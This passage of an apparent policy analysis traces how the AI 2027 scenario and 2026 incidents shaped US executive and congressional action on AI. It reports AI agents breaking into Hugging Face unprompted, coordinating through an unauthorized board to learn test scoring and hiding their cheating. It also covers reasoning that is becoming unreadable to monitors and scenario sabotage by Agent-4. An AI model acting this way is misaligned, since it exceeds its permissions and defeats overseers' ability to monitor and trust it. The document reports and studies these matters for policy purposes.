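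A much smaller part of the plan addressed control. The administration acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output. It proposed research, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding AI systems and keeping them under control, and it wanted the Commerce Department to test the most advanced models for national security risks. But it named no point at which an American company should slow down, so the research would proceed alongside the race, and its findings would not require any company to pause.

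The fear of a Chinese lead expressed in the plan comes at least partly from a dispute over telephone networks years before AI 2027 was published. Kratsios traced the export program to Trump's first term, when he traveled the world trying to talk governments out of buying cheap 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. He concluded that having the best technology was not enough if a subsidized rival reached customers first.

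The part on control has a more interesting connection through Dean Ball, whom Statecraft names as the plan's lead author. In October 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo co-wrote an article in *Time* calling for more transparency from the leading AI companies. Kratsios said that many outsiders' ideas reached the plan through Ball. So at least one person who shaped White House policy knew Kokotajlo and some of his concerns before AI 2027 existed, though this does not show that Ball took anything from the story. Before the scenario appeared, the Center for AI Policy had also asked the administration for research into how AI works.

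### The forecast's moving dates

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027, and that he now usually put AGI at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The following month, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates. Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner, for instance, reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom."

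In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 reply, the AI Futures Project objected that reporters had compared the authors' old most likely year with their new medians. Measured from the middle of 2027 to December 2030, the delay is about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, so the reporters' comparison added roughly a year.

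The table gives the medians for AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

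In the last row, the direction reverses, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves its medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. It makes a similar change for the automated coder, an earlier milestone at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

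Much of the change came from measurements of how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time it would take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was every four. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle reliably, from three years of work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at a steady four months each would alone bring the milestone forward by about six months.

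The AI 2027 team also compared events with the scenario and found that they were moving at about 65 percent of its pace. In AI 2027, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028. An update in August 2026 moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, AI that matches the best programmers would arrive in 2027.

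Krishnan is the only official who seems to have used the slower forecast against the scenario. The evidence comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan had noticed Kokotajlo's new dates and was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods." The phrase is Marcus's, and he had disliked AI 2027 from the start, but his account connects Krishnan to the scenario by name, which Krishnan's August post does not. Sacks and Krishnan had both declared the idea dead three months before Kokotajlo's November remark, so the new dates can at most have confirmed their view. None of the three officials appears to have commented on the forecast when its dates moved earlier again.

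Marcus argued that the United States had built its whole national policy around AGI arriving during Trump's second term, and that many of AI 2027's talking points had resonated in Washington. This is hard to reconcile with what the three officials running the policy said. They were building data centers and promoting exports, but one talked about 5G, and the other two had said publicly that AGI was not imminent.

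A later date doesn't refute the warning. Someone who thinks AI will take over AI research in 2030 faces the same choice as the committee in the story, but has more time to prepare. The AI Futures Project made this argument in January. The group still believed that superintelligence might come soon, that governments should be ready, and that the speed of takeoff mattered at least as much as its starting date.

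Officials could still reasonably respond to a delay. If AGI is ten years away, expensive restrictions today are harder to justify, and researchers have longer to learn how to control AI. Forecasters who miss one date also deserve somewhat less trust about the next. But a delay of two or three years justifies only a small response. The delay's main effect may be political, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's April 2026 median forecasts put the automated coder within Trump's presidency and AGI shortly after it.

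### Mythos and the return of model reviews

President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that officials had been using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

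Less than a year later, the center was preparing to review unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, which had agreed to provide early access. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had also alarmed Vance that spring. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that officials considered it a risk to national security. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview and wanted to raise the number to 120, but the White House objected. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products. Officials were also discussing an executive order that could create a formal government review of new models, perhaps similar to one being developed in Britain.

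The administration's stated reason was the risk of cyberattacks. The White House also had an even more ordinary worry, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. Lawfare described the emerging policy as "dominating AI by understanding it," and expected the order to have companies share information about new models with the government's cybersecurity programs. The alarm over Mythos was about people using a capable AI to break into computer systems, rather than about the model disobeying anyone.

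Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concluded that the administration had come to see safety concerns as more than hand-wringing. That is true of concerns about hacking, but the evidence doesn't show that it is true of concerns about losing control of AI. A government can fear what hackers might do with Mythos and still assume that Mythos will follow instructions.

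Testing also entered military policy. According to the Arms Control Association, a national security memorandum told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but also required rigorous testing of AI systems to protect "American warfighters." Soldiers need systems that work and that an enemy can't tamper with. Testing for those qualities might also reveal an AI with its own goals, though that was not the stated purpose.

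People outside government who were sympathetic to Trump argued for wider preparation in similar terms. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the America First Policy Institute called new model releases "national security events" and warned against fixating on cyberattacks. It listed other dangers, including new biological weapons, and worried that the country was unready to keep such capabilities from its adversaries. Its broader argument was still about what enemies might do with AI.

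### The Hugging Face break-in and the Accord

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, investigated the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot."

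This incident resembles the loss-of-control warning more closely than any other 2026 event that bears on White House policy. The agents belonged to an American company, no Chinese hacker or terrorist was involved, and like Agent-4, they treated a boundary as an obstacle to success, in this case a good score. But their aim of learning how a test was graded was far more limited than taking over, and they showed no sign of Agent-4's long-term scheming.

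On September 29, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Despite the name, the administration had not accepted the central idea of AI 2027. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for all AI, without changing the legal definition. An official who now speaks of superintelligence may therefore be referring to ordinary AI, such as a customer service chatbot.

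Under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due January 31, 2027. Because these duties apply only to American companies, the Accord is better evidence of concern about American AI than anything in the Action Plan.

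The Accord's terms don't specify which concern was behind it. An auditor might check whether spies could steal a model, whether customers could misuse it, or whether the company could stop its own agents from misbehaving. The Accord came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which makes the last concern more plausible than it would have been after Mythos alone. But officials had been considering oversight since the spring, and an agreement between a president and six large companies takes time to negotiate, so work on it may have begun before the break-in.

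### Talks with China

The administration also began to test the assumption that China would never cooperate on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control."

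The phrase comes closer to the loss-of-control warning than most of what American officials had said publicly, but it can also mean something narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included this. A rule that a human must approve a missile launch protects against a machine in the chain of command that malfunctions or acts too quickly, but not against a system like Agent-5, whose advice officials are happy to approve.

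The incident channel could matter more, because it would let one side report an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. In AI 2027, each government learns about the other's AI mainly through spies, and neither can tell whether the other is about to lose control. Vance's question from Rome is still unanswered, because neither government has agreed to stop anything. But Kratsios had treated China's refusal as a settled fact in Berkeley a year earlier, and the talks show that the administration no longer did.

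### Events or scenarios

The simplest explanation is that events persuaded officials. The reviews came after Mythos and dealt with what it could do. Officials did not need a scenario to suggest pre-release testing, because the idea dated from the Biden administration and had a precedent in Britain. The reviews also fit the Trump administration's earlier position, if Mythos counted as evidence that existing law could not protect the economy and national security. Lawfare describes that position as limited intervention until such evidence appeared.

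Other changes would have pushed the White House toward caution even if no one there had thought about superintelligence. Sacks, the most prominent opponent of safety measures, left his job as AI adviser for a seat on a White House advisory council shortly before the reviews returned. Voters were angry about data centers, and the pitch that Platformer summarized as "get rich and beat China" had not won many of them over.

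The rival explanation is that scenarios had prepared officials to recognize the danger. In AI 2027, training Agent-1 to write code and use the web also makes it a good hacker. Someone who remembered that passage might have seen Mythos as the beginning of a sequence rather than a single alarming product. Vance is the obvious candidate, since he had read the scenario and called the heads of the AI companies in April 2026. The scenario may also have influenced the White House through Ball, who knew Kokotajlo.

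But there is little sign that officials who had read the scenario acted before the events or went further than the events required, as they should have if it had prepared them. Vance proposed nothing in Rome, and the first measures of 2026 were narrower than the scenario's warning because they concerned hackers rather than the AI's own aims. No official appears to have credited AI 2027, or any other scenario, with the model reviews, the Accord or the talks with China. That is weak evidence, and the scenario may still have prepared some officials, especially Vance. But the events alone explain when officials acted and most of what they did.

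Critics doubt that the change was fundamental. Two days after the signing of the Accord, Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argued that because the administration treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can "oppose the slowing of American AI development as strategically dangerous." The America First Policy Institute, which admires the administration, similarly called AI dominance the "north star" of White House policy. On this reading, officials accept safety measures as long as they help America stay ahead or at least don't make it fall behind.

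The White House's objection to Anthropic's expansion of Mythos is partial evidence against the criticism, because it shows that officials were willing to hold back a leading American product. But that objection and pre-release reviews restrict only the distribution of finished models. They don't stop a company from using its newest AI to build the next one, which is where AI 2027 places the danger. The Accord could reach further, since its standards are supposed to cover what happens inside the companies. That will depend on whether the standards due in January specify when a company must stop using an AI it no longer trusts.

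## Senators and representatives in 2026: testimony and bills

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, testified in person before a Senate subcommittee. He said the government should make the leading AI companies, which had signed the White House Accord the day before, slow their work on automating AI research. Reporters recorded how the legislators responded.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the subcommittee, which oversees disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its senior Democrat is Andy Kim of New Jersey. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the hearing was about attacks by AI agents. The main example was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. The other witnesses were Chris Painter of METR, which had investigated the break-in; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies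 deception by AI; the law professor Paul Ohm; and the cybersecurity executive Kurt Gaudette. Hawley said he had also invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, who declined.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and that they were starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He thought they could succeed "any year now" and put the chance at about 50 percent by the end of 2028. That date is between his April medians for the automated coder and for AGI.

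Kokotajlo then compared people today to managers with AI employees. Once AI does the research, he said, they would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs. A board knows mostly what management tells it, and here AIs would write the explanations while the work kept speeding up. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo expected automated research to involve groups hundreds of times larger. That is roughly the scale of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3.

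He quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam to show that the change had begun. Selsam wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage deeply with his AI's explanations.

Kokotajlo said the danger was that AIs sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and hide it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task. They had been through some alignment training, and their reasonable scores on alignment tests had given no warning. He feared that companies would mistake "duct tape" for a solution, much as OpenBrain does in the race ending of AI 2027.

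He gave three reasons to expect such problems to become harder to notice. AIs increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so tests will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Developers have been able to follow an AI's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. And AIs are getting so good at hacking that they may be able to alter the records of their actions. If companies still let AIs design the next AIs, an undetected fault in one generation could shape every later one.

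This is the central mechanism of AI 2027, but Kokotajlo did not mention the scenario, its characters or its endings in his five-minute statement. He also did not mention China, and described a race between two American companies. A senator who heard only this statement would have heard the loss-of-control warning and almost none of the competition message.

### What he asked Congress to do

Kokotajlo first asked for far more openness. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He compared this to inviting an inspector to Jurassic Park after a worker's death and forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose their incident logs, the share of computing power they devote to alignment and control, and information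 that would help outsiders predict how fast AI is improving.

In a second, more radical request, he suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development to, for example, 10 percent. He said each company was using about half. The freed computing power could go to products, safety research and lower prices.

A limit on the *share* of computing power used for AI research would allow more research as companies grew. If a company doubled its total computing power every year, 10 percent of the new total would equal its old research budget after about two years and four months. Officials would also have to decide what counts as AI research, since an experiment on controlling a model can look much like an experiment on improving it. Kokotajlo proposed judging the policy by whether progress toward automated research visibly slowed. Altman,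 Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all endorsed slowing the most advanced work, and he said a visible slowdown would show the public that they meant it.

LaCasse also reports the suggestion that such limits would slow China, probably because Chinese companies follow American advances, as Zvi Mowshowitz had argued after the 2025 House hearing. Chinese companies might slow down if American ones did, but they would still have a smaller gap to close.

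### What the senators asked

Reporters quoted or described eight senators. The table sorts them by the same four readings used for the House hearing in June 2025, with a row for those who mainly raised something else.

| Reading | Senators | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Hawley, Kim, Gallego, Blumenthal | 4 |
| Competition | Scott, Ernst | 2 |
| Both at once | Peters | 1 |
| Rejection of the premise | None | 0 |
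| Neither warning | Moody | 1 |

These placements are less certain than those for 2025 because they rest on the remarks reporters chose to publish. The totals also can't show that Congress as a whole had changed its mind, because the two hearings were on different subjects. Half of the members who spoke in 2025 stressed competition alone, at a hearing about China held by a committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The 2026 hearing, where half of the senators stressed control, was held by a disaster subcommittee and was about rogue AI.

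Hawley belongs in the first row with a qualification. LaCasse reports that he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. He treated AI as a dangerous product. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this position put him at odds with the president and much of his party.

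Hawley also opposed exempting the AI companies from antitrust law, because he did not want them "colluding any further." Companies may need such an exemption to agree among themselves to slow down. His opposition made voluntary restraint harder and left government compulsion, which Kokotajlo had asked for, as the alternative. But there is no sign that Hawley endorsed a limit on computing power for research.

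A day after the companies signed the Accord, Kim said he worried that companies might never report many incidents, and that he thought there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for several dangers, including loss of control.

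Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, acknowledged fears about AI and wanted stronger safeguards, so she could arguably go in the row for both warnings. But her deciding argument was about China: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She stated as fact what Vance had put to Ross Douthat as a question in May 2025. Her remark came about a week after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

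Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, took both warnings seriously and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place." He said a slowdown could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not adopt similar limits. By that reasoning, an agreement with China would resolve the dilemma.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was the only senator quoted as doubting the assumption about China. He asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents run loose in a society it controls so closely. This is a good reason to think that Beijing would want to control its AI, but a weaker reason to think that it would slow its research, since a government can censor chatbots and still race to build better ones. In AI 2027, China's leaders want to control their AI as much as anyone does, but they lose control because they are in a hurry.

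Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AIs communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said, because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable technical solution. The slowdown ending depends in part on readable reasoning, because that is why its researchers can trust Safer-1.

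Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, raised fraud and harm to children and asked about incident reporting. Hobbhahn also told the senators that companies might have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and nobody was quoted as disputing that AI would soon automate research. Hobbhahn (2026) supported his concern in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* with a test in which Claude speeds up the training of a small model. Claude made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. The first figure is apparently the one Jack Clark submitted to the House committee in 2025.

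The hearing also bears on SE Gyges's complaint that AI 2027's thriller about China distracts readers from safety. Kokotajlo's opening statement had no characters from China, spies or stolen models, yet four of the eight senators talked about China, and three of them gave it as a reason for caution about slowing down. These senators' concern about competition with China does not seem to have depended on the plot of AI 2027.

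### Earlier alarms in Congress

Legislators had been getting more anxious since the spring. Anthropic's Mythos was the immediate cause of their anxiety at the House Oversight roundtable on April 16. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country, in running the AI race, "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction," according to the Office of Rep. Min. His question connected the two warnings more closely than most members' statements in 2025 had, but he didn't say what the country should do about it.

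The answers differed. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill people but wanted serious government funding for safety research. Mark Beall, who had told the House committee in 2025 that people could lose control of superintelligence, warned this time that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time.

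John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had an unusual worry that an AI model might reach its own moral conclusion and stop American forces from taking lethal action. This is a fear of losing control, but the obvious remedy is a more obedient weapon, and someone who wanted only that might not object to an AI race.

The Hugging Face break-in gave legislators a more specific case to discuss. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited it when she called for national laboratories and security experts to test advanced models. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed that independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department review the security of the most powerful models. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published a report of that proposal alongside the Kill Switch Act, which he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran.

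People inside the laboratories also raised concerns. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of racing to "self-improving superintelligence." Common Dreams reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said developers continued partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible rivals would do it if they didn't. Vance had made a similar argument about China.

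*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency." In a September 9 letter, Sen. Blumenthal told Altman he was seriously alarmed by new evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). He also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted outside audits and that its newest model was harder to audit and more prone to deceive.

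Hawley also wrote to Altman, in a letter that opened the investigation leading up to the hearing. Hawley called the company's decisions "reckless," according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he also wrote that more AI experts were warning of existential risks, and cited three Anthropic researchers who had spoken out that week. Three weeks later he told the hearing he was unsure about extinction, so he had used those warnings to justify an inquiry without fully accepting them.

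Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Nobody from an AI company was due to speak, whereas at the Senate's AI forums in 2023, technology executives had told senators which rules they could accept. Because the briefing was private, the guest list is evidence of what Sanders wanted his colleagues to hear, but not of how they responded.

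### What legislators cited

In 2026, none of these legislators appears to have cited AI 2027 or any other scenario. They drew on incidents and on warnings from people who build or study AI, and several used more than one kind of evidence.

| What the legislator cited | Legislators |
|---|---|
| A scenario | None |
| A real incident | Blumenthal, Cantwell, Casar, Hawley, Lieu, Sanders |
| Laboratory staff | Casar, Hawley, Lieu, Sanders |
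| Outside scientists or experts | Hawley, Sanders |

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, appears in the table twice. A letter to OpenAI published by his office cited the break-in and called for hearings and federal safeguards. He also treated the Anthropic researchers' warnings as an emergency. An article from Rep. Lieu's office likewise cited incidents and a statement by AI company employees who wanted government help to deliberately slow development.

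Such evidence is harder to dismiss as fiction, since OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into another company and Coxon had given up his job. Hawley's subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to testify, which suggests that someone there knew his work, although his resignation from OpenAI was an equally obvious reason to invite him.

The scenario could also have reached Congress through laboratory staff. According to IFP, a think tank, over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July calling for the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Coxon's warning about self-improving AI was about the same process. Some of these people have probably read AI 2027, but they also see automated research every day at work and would know about it without reading the scenario.

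### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar went furthest toward turning the loss-of-control warning into law. On September 23 they unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. In an interview with Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), Sanders asked whether "we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control. Employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

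*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The first sets a much lower bar than beating the best humans at everything. It is closer to AGI, and some existing systems might meet it. The magazine Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about its uses in medicine.

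The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans before developing a system and obtain approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor advanced AI at every stage, oversee the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An individual who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved.

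Monitoring at every stage would cover AI that a company uses only internally. Raja Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act might have missed such AI. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, officials could in principle have stopped OpenBrain from developing Agent-4 at all.

The bill would also ban what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which is how they address automated research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Self-modification comes closest to the takeoff in AI 2027, but there Agent-4 designs Agent-5 as a successor, and a company could argue that an AI that writes code for a new model has not modified itself. The general pause would stop such work while it lasted. Afterward, much would depend on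 how the new department defined the terms.

The ban on AI that can deceive people could have even wider effects. A week later, Painter told senators that OpenAI's agents had spent days concealing how they cheated on their tests, so the ban, read literally, might already cover some systems that companies use.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it has not become law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but even he wanted "a more measured approach." In a speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

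### The objection about China

The main strategic objection, which Vance had raised in Rome, is that China might continue after American companies stopped. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The day before the bill came out, President Trump had said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He added that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead.

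Casar replied that companies in other industries don't get to set their own limits based on how much risk they will take. That is a fair answer to companies that prefer voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address what happens if China continues. The sponsors deal with China elsewhere in their bill, which would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to keep anyone else from building it. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi.

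However, the sponsors' summary does not make the American ban conditional on China's agreement. The United States would stop first and negotiate afterward, using export controls to hold China back. Those controls might delay China, but smugglers have already evaded them on a large scale, as Beall told the House committee. A large lead would make a temporary pause safer, so Trump's boast is, if anything, a reason to think the country could risk one. It can't justify a permanent ban, because a rival that keeps working will eventually close any lead.

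Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. On the same grounds, he could reply that if nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. That would answer people who fear a Chinese victory, provided they accept that China could not control the AI either. It would be less reassuring to people who fear an accident in China, a danger Jill Tokuda raised in 2025, because only China's participation would remove that danger.

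On the day the bill came out, Ro Khanna, who had become the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said the country urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." At the 2025 hearing he had asked about mandatory checks on high-risk AI but had not mentioned loss of control or a deal with Beijing. By September 2026 he also wanted certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. His position had become much stronger, though in a direction he already favored.

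### Narrower bills

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was drafting a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and the majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Klobuchar spoke broadly of guardrails against "the risks posed by AI systems." Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats," which suggests the bill would cover people misusing AI but not loss of control.

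*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributed the draft largely to Coxon's resignation. But companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text less than two days after he resigned, so the senators had probably started earlier. His warning may have made the bill more urgent without inspiring it. If Cruz's description is accurate, the warning also did little to shape the bill's contents, since Coxon had warned about AI that improves itself.

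Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when AI agents hack computers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Ohm told the subcommittee that existing hacking laws often require proof of intent. If an agent breaks in without orders, there may be no person whose intent a prosecutor can prove. Hawley planned to punish reckless design and use. Ohm wanted to go further and make developers pay for the gravest harms even if they had not been careless.

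Liability would apply to American companies and give them a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, but it works only if somebody notices the harm and can sue. Agent-4's sabotage happens inside OpenBrain, where the company might be the only victim and might never find out. Kokotajlo's limit on research computing would apply before such a system existed.

Casar moved closer to that approach in November, when he called a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. This would be narrower than banning superintelligence, but it would target the step that drives the AI 2027 scenario. It would also be hard to define. If AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, a literal ban would outlaw their ordinary work, so Casar would have to say how much of the research people must still do themselves.

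The next Congress may have a better place to settle this. LaCasse reported that, before the midterms, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they regained the chamber. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research specifically.

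## The authors' second scenario, AI 2040, and the missing answer to China

None of the bills that legislators promoted in 2026 answered Vance's question about what happens if America pauses AI and China does not. AI 2027 had not answered it either, because it left policy advice for later. The AI Futures Project published that advice on July 9, 2026 as a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China slow down together, and each can check what the other is doing.

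Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo returned from the first team, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them. Greenblatt had defended the idea of a fast takeoff against Steve Newman's objection. Scott Alexander wrote some of the text but is not a listed author. He explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this was partly because he had written less of it and partly because he wanted to discuss it freely.

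### Why the authors began recommending

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced AI 2040 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but considered it plausible enough to aim for. They suspected that the heads of AI companies kept racing because each thought the world would be safer if he won than if Xi Jinping or a rival executive did. They agreed that people should usually choose the lesser evil, but thought racing carried too high a chance of extinction or global dictatorship, and wanted to describe a good alternative.

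The AI Futures Project chose a story because of a method it calls scenario scrutiny, which it had set out in October 2025. Someone proposing a policy writes a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. If the story is hard to write, or reveals side effects nobody had mentioned, the policy is weaker than it looked. The group thought that most AI policies would fail this test, and that people rarely apply it because it might embarrass their own side.

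In the October discussion, the authors counted it against a plan, though not decisively, if it needed any major actor to depart from its own incentives. Plan A has this weakness. Alexander explained that America makes only good choices in the story because the authors decided it would, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The story therefore tests whether China would go along with a wise American government, but not whether America would have one. The first test is more useful for Vance's question, which was about China.

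In October a reader had also asked whom the authors were trying to reach, since none of them ran a branch of government. Kokotajlo replied that their first priority was to be correct and their second to explain their ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Targeting specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority." He said they did talk with people in government and partisans on both sides, and that the strategy seemed to have worked. Another reader thought that anyone who expected disaster so soon should be organizing voters. Kokotajlo answered that his skill was forecasting and other people would do advocacy better.

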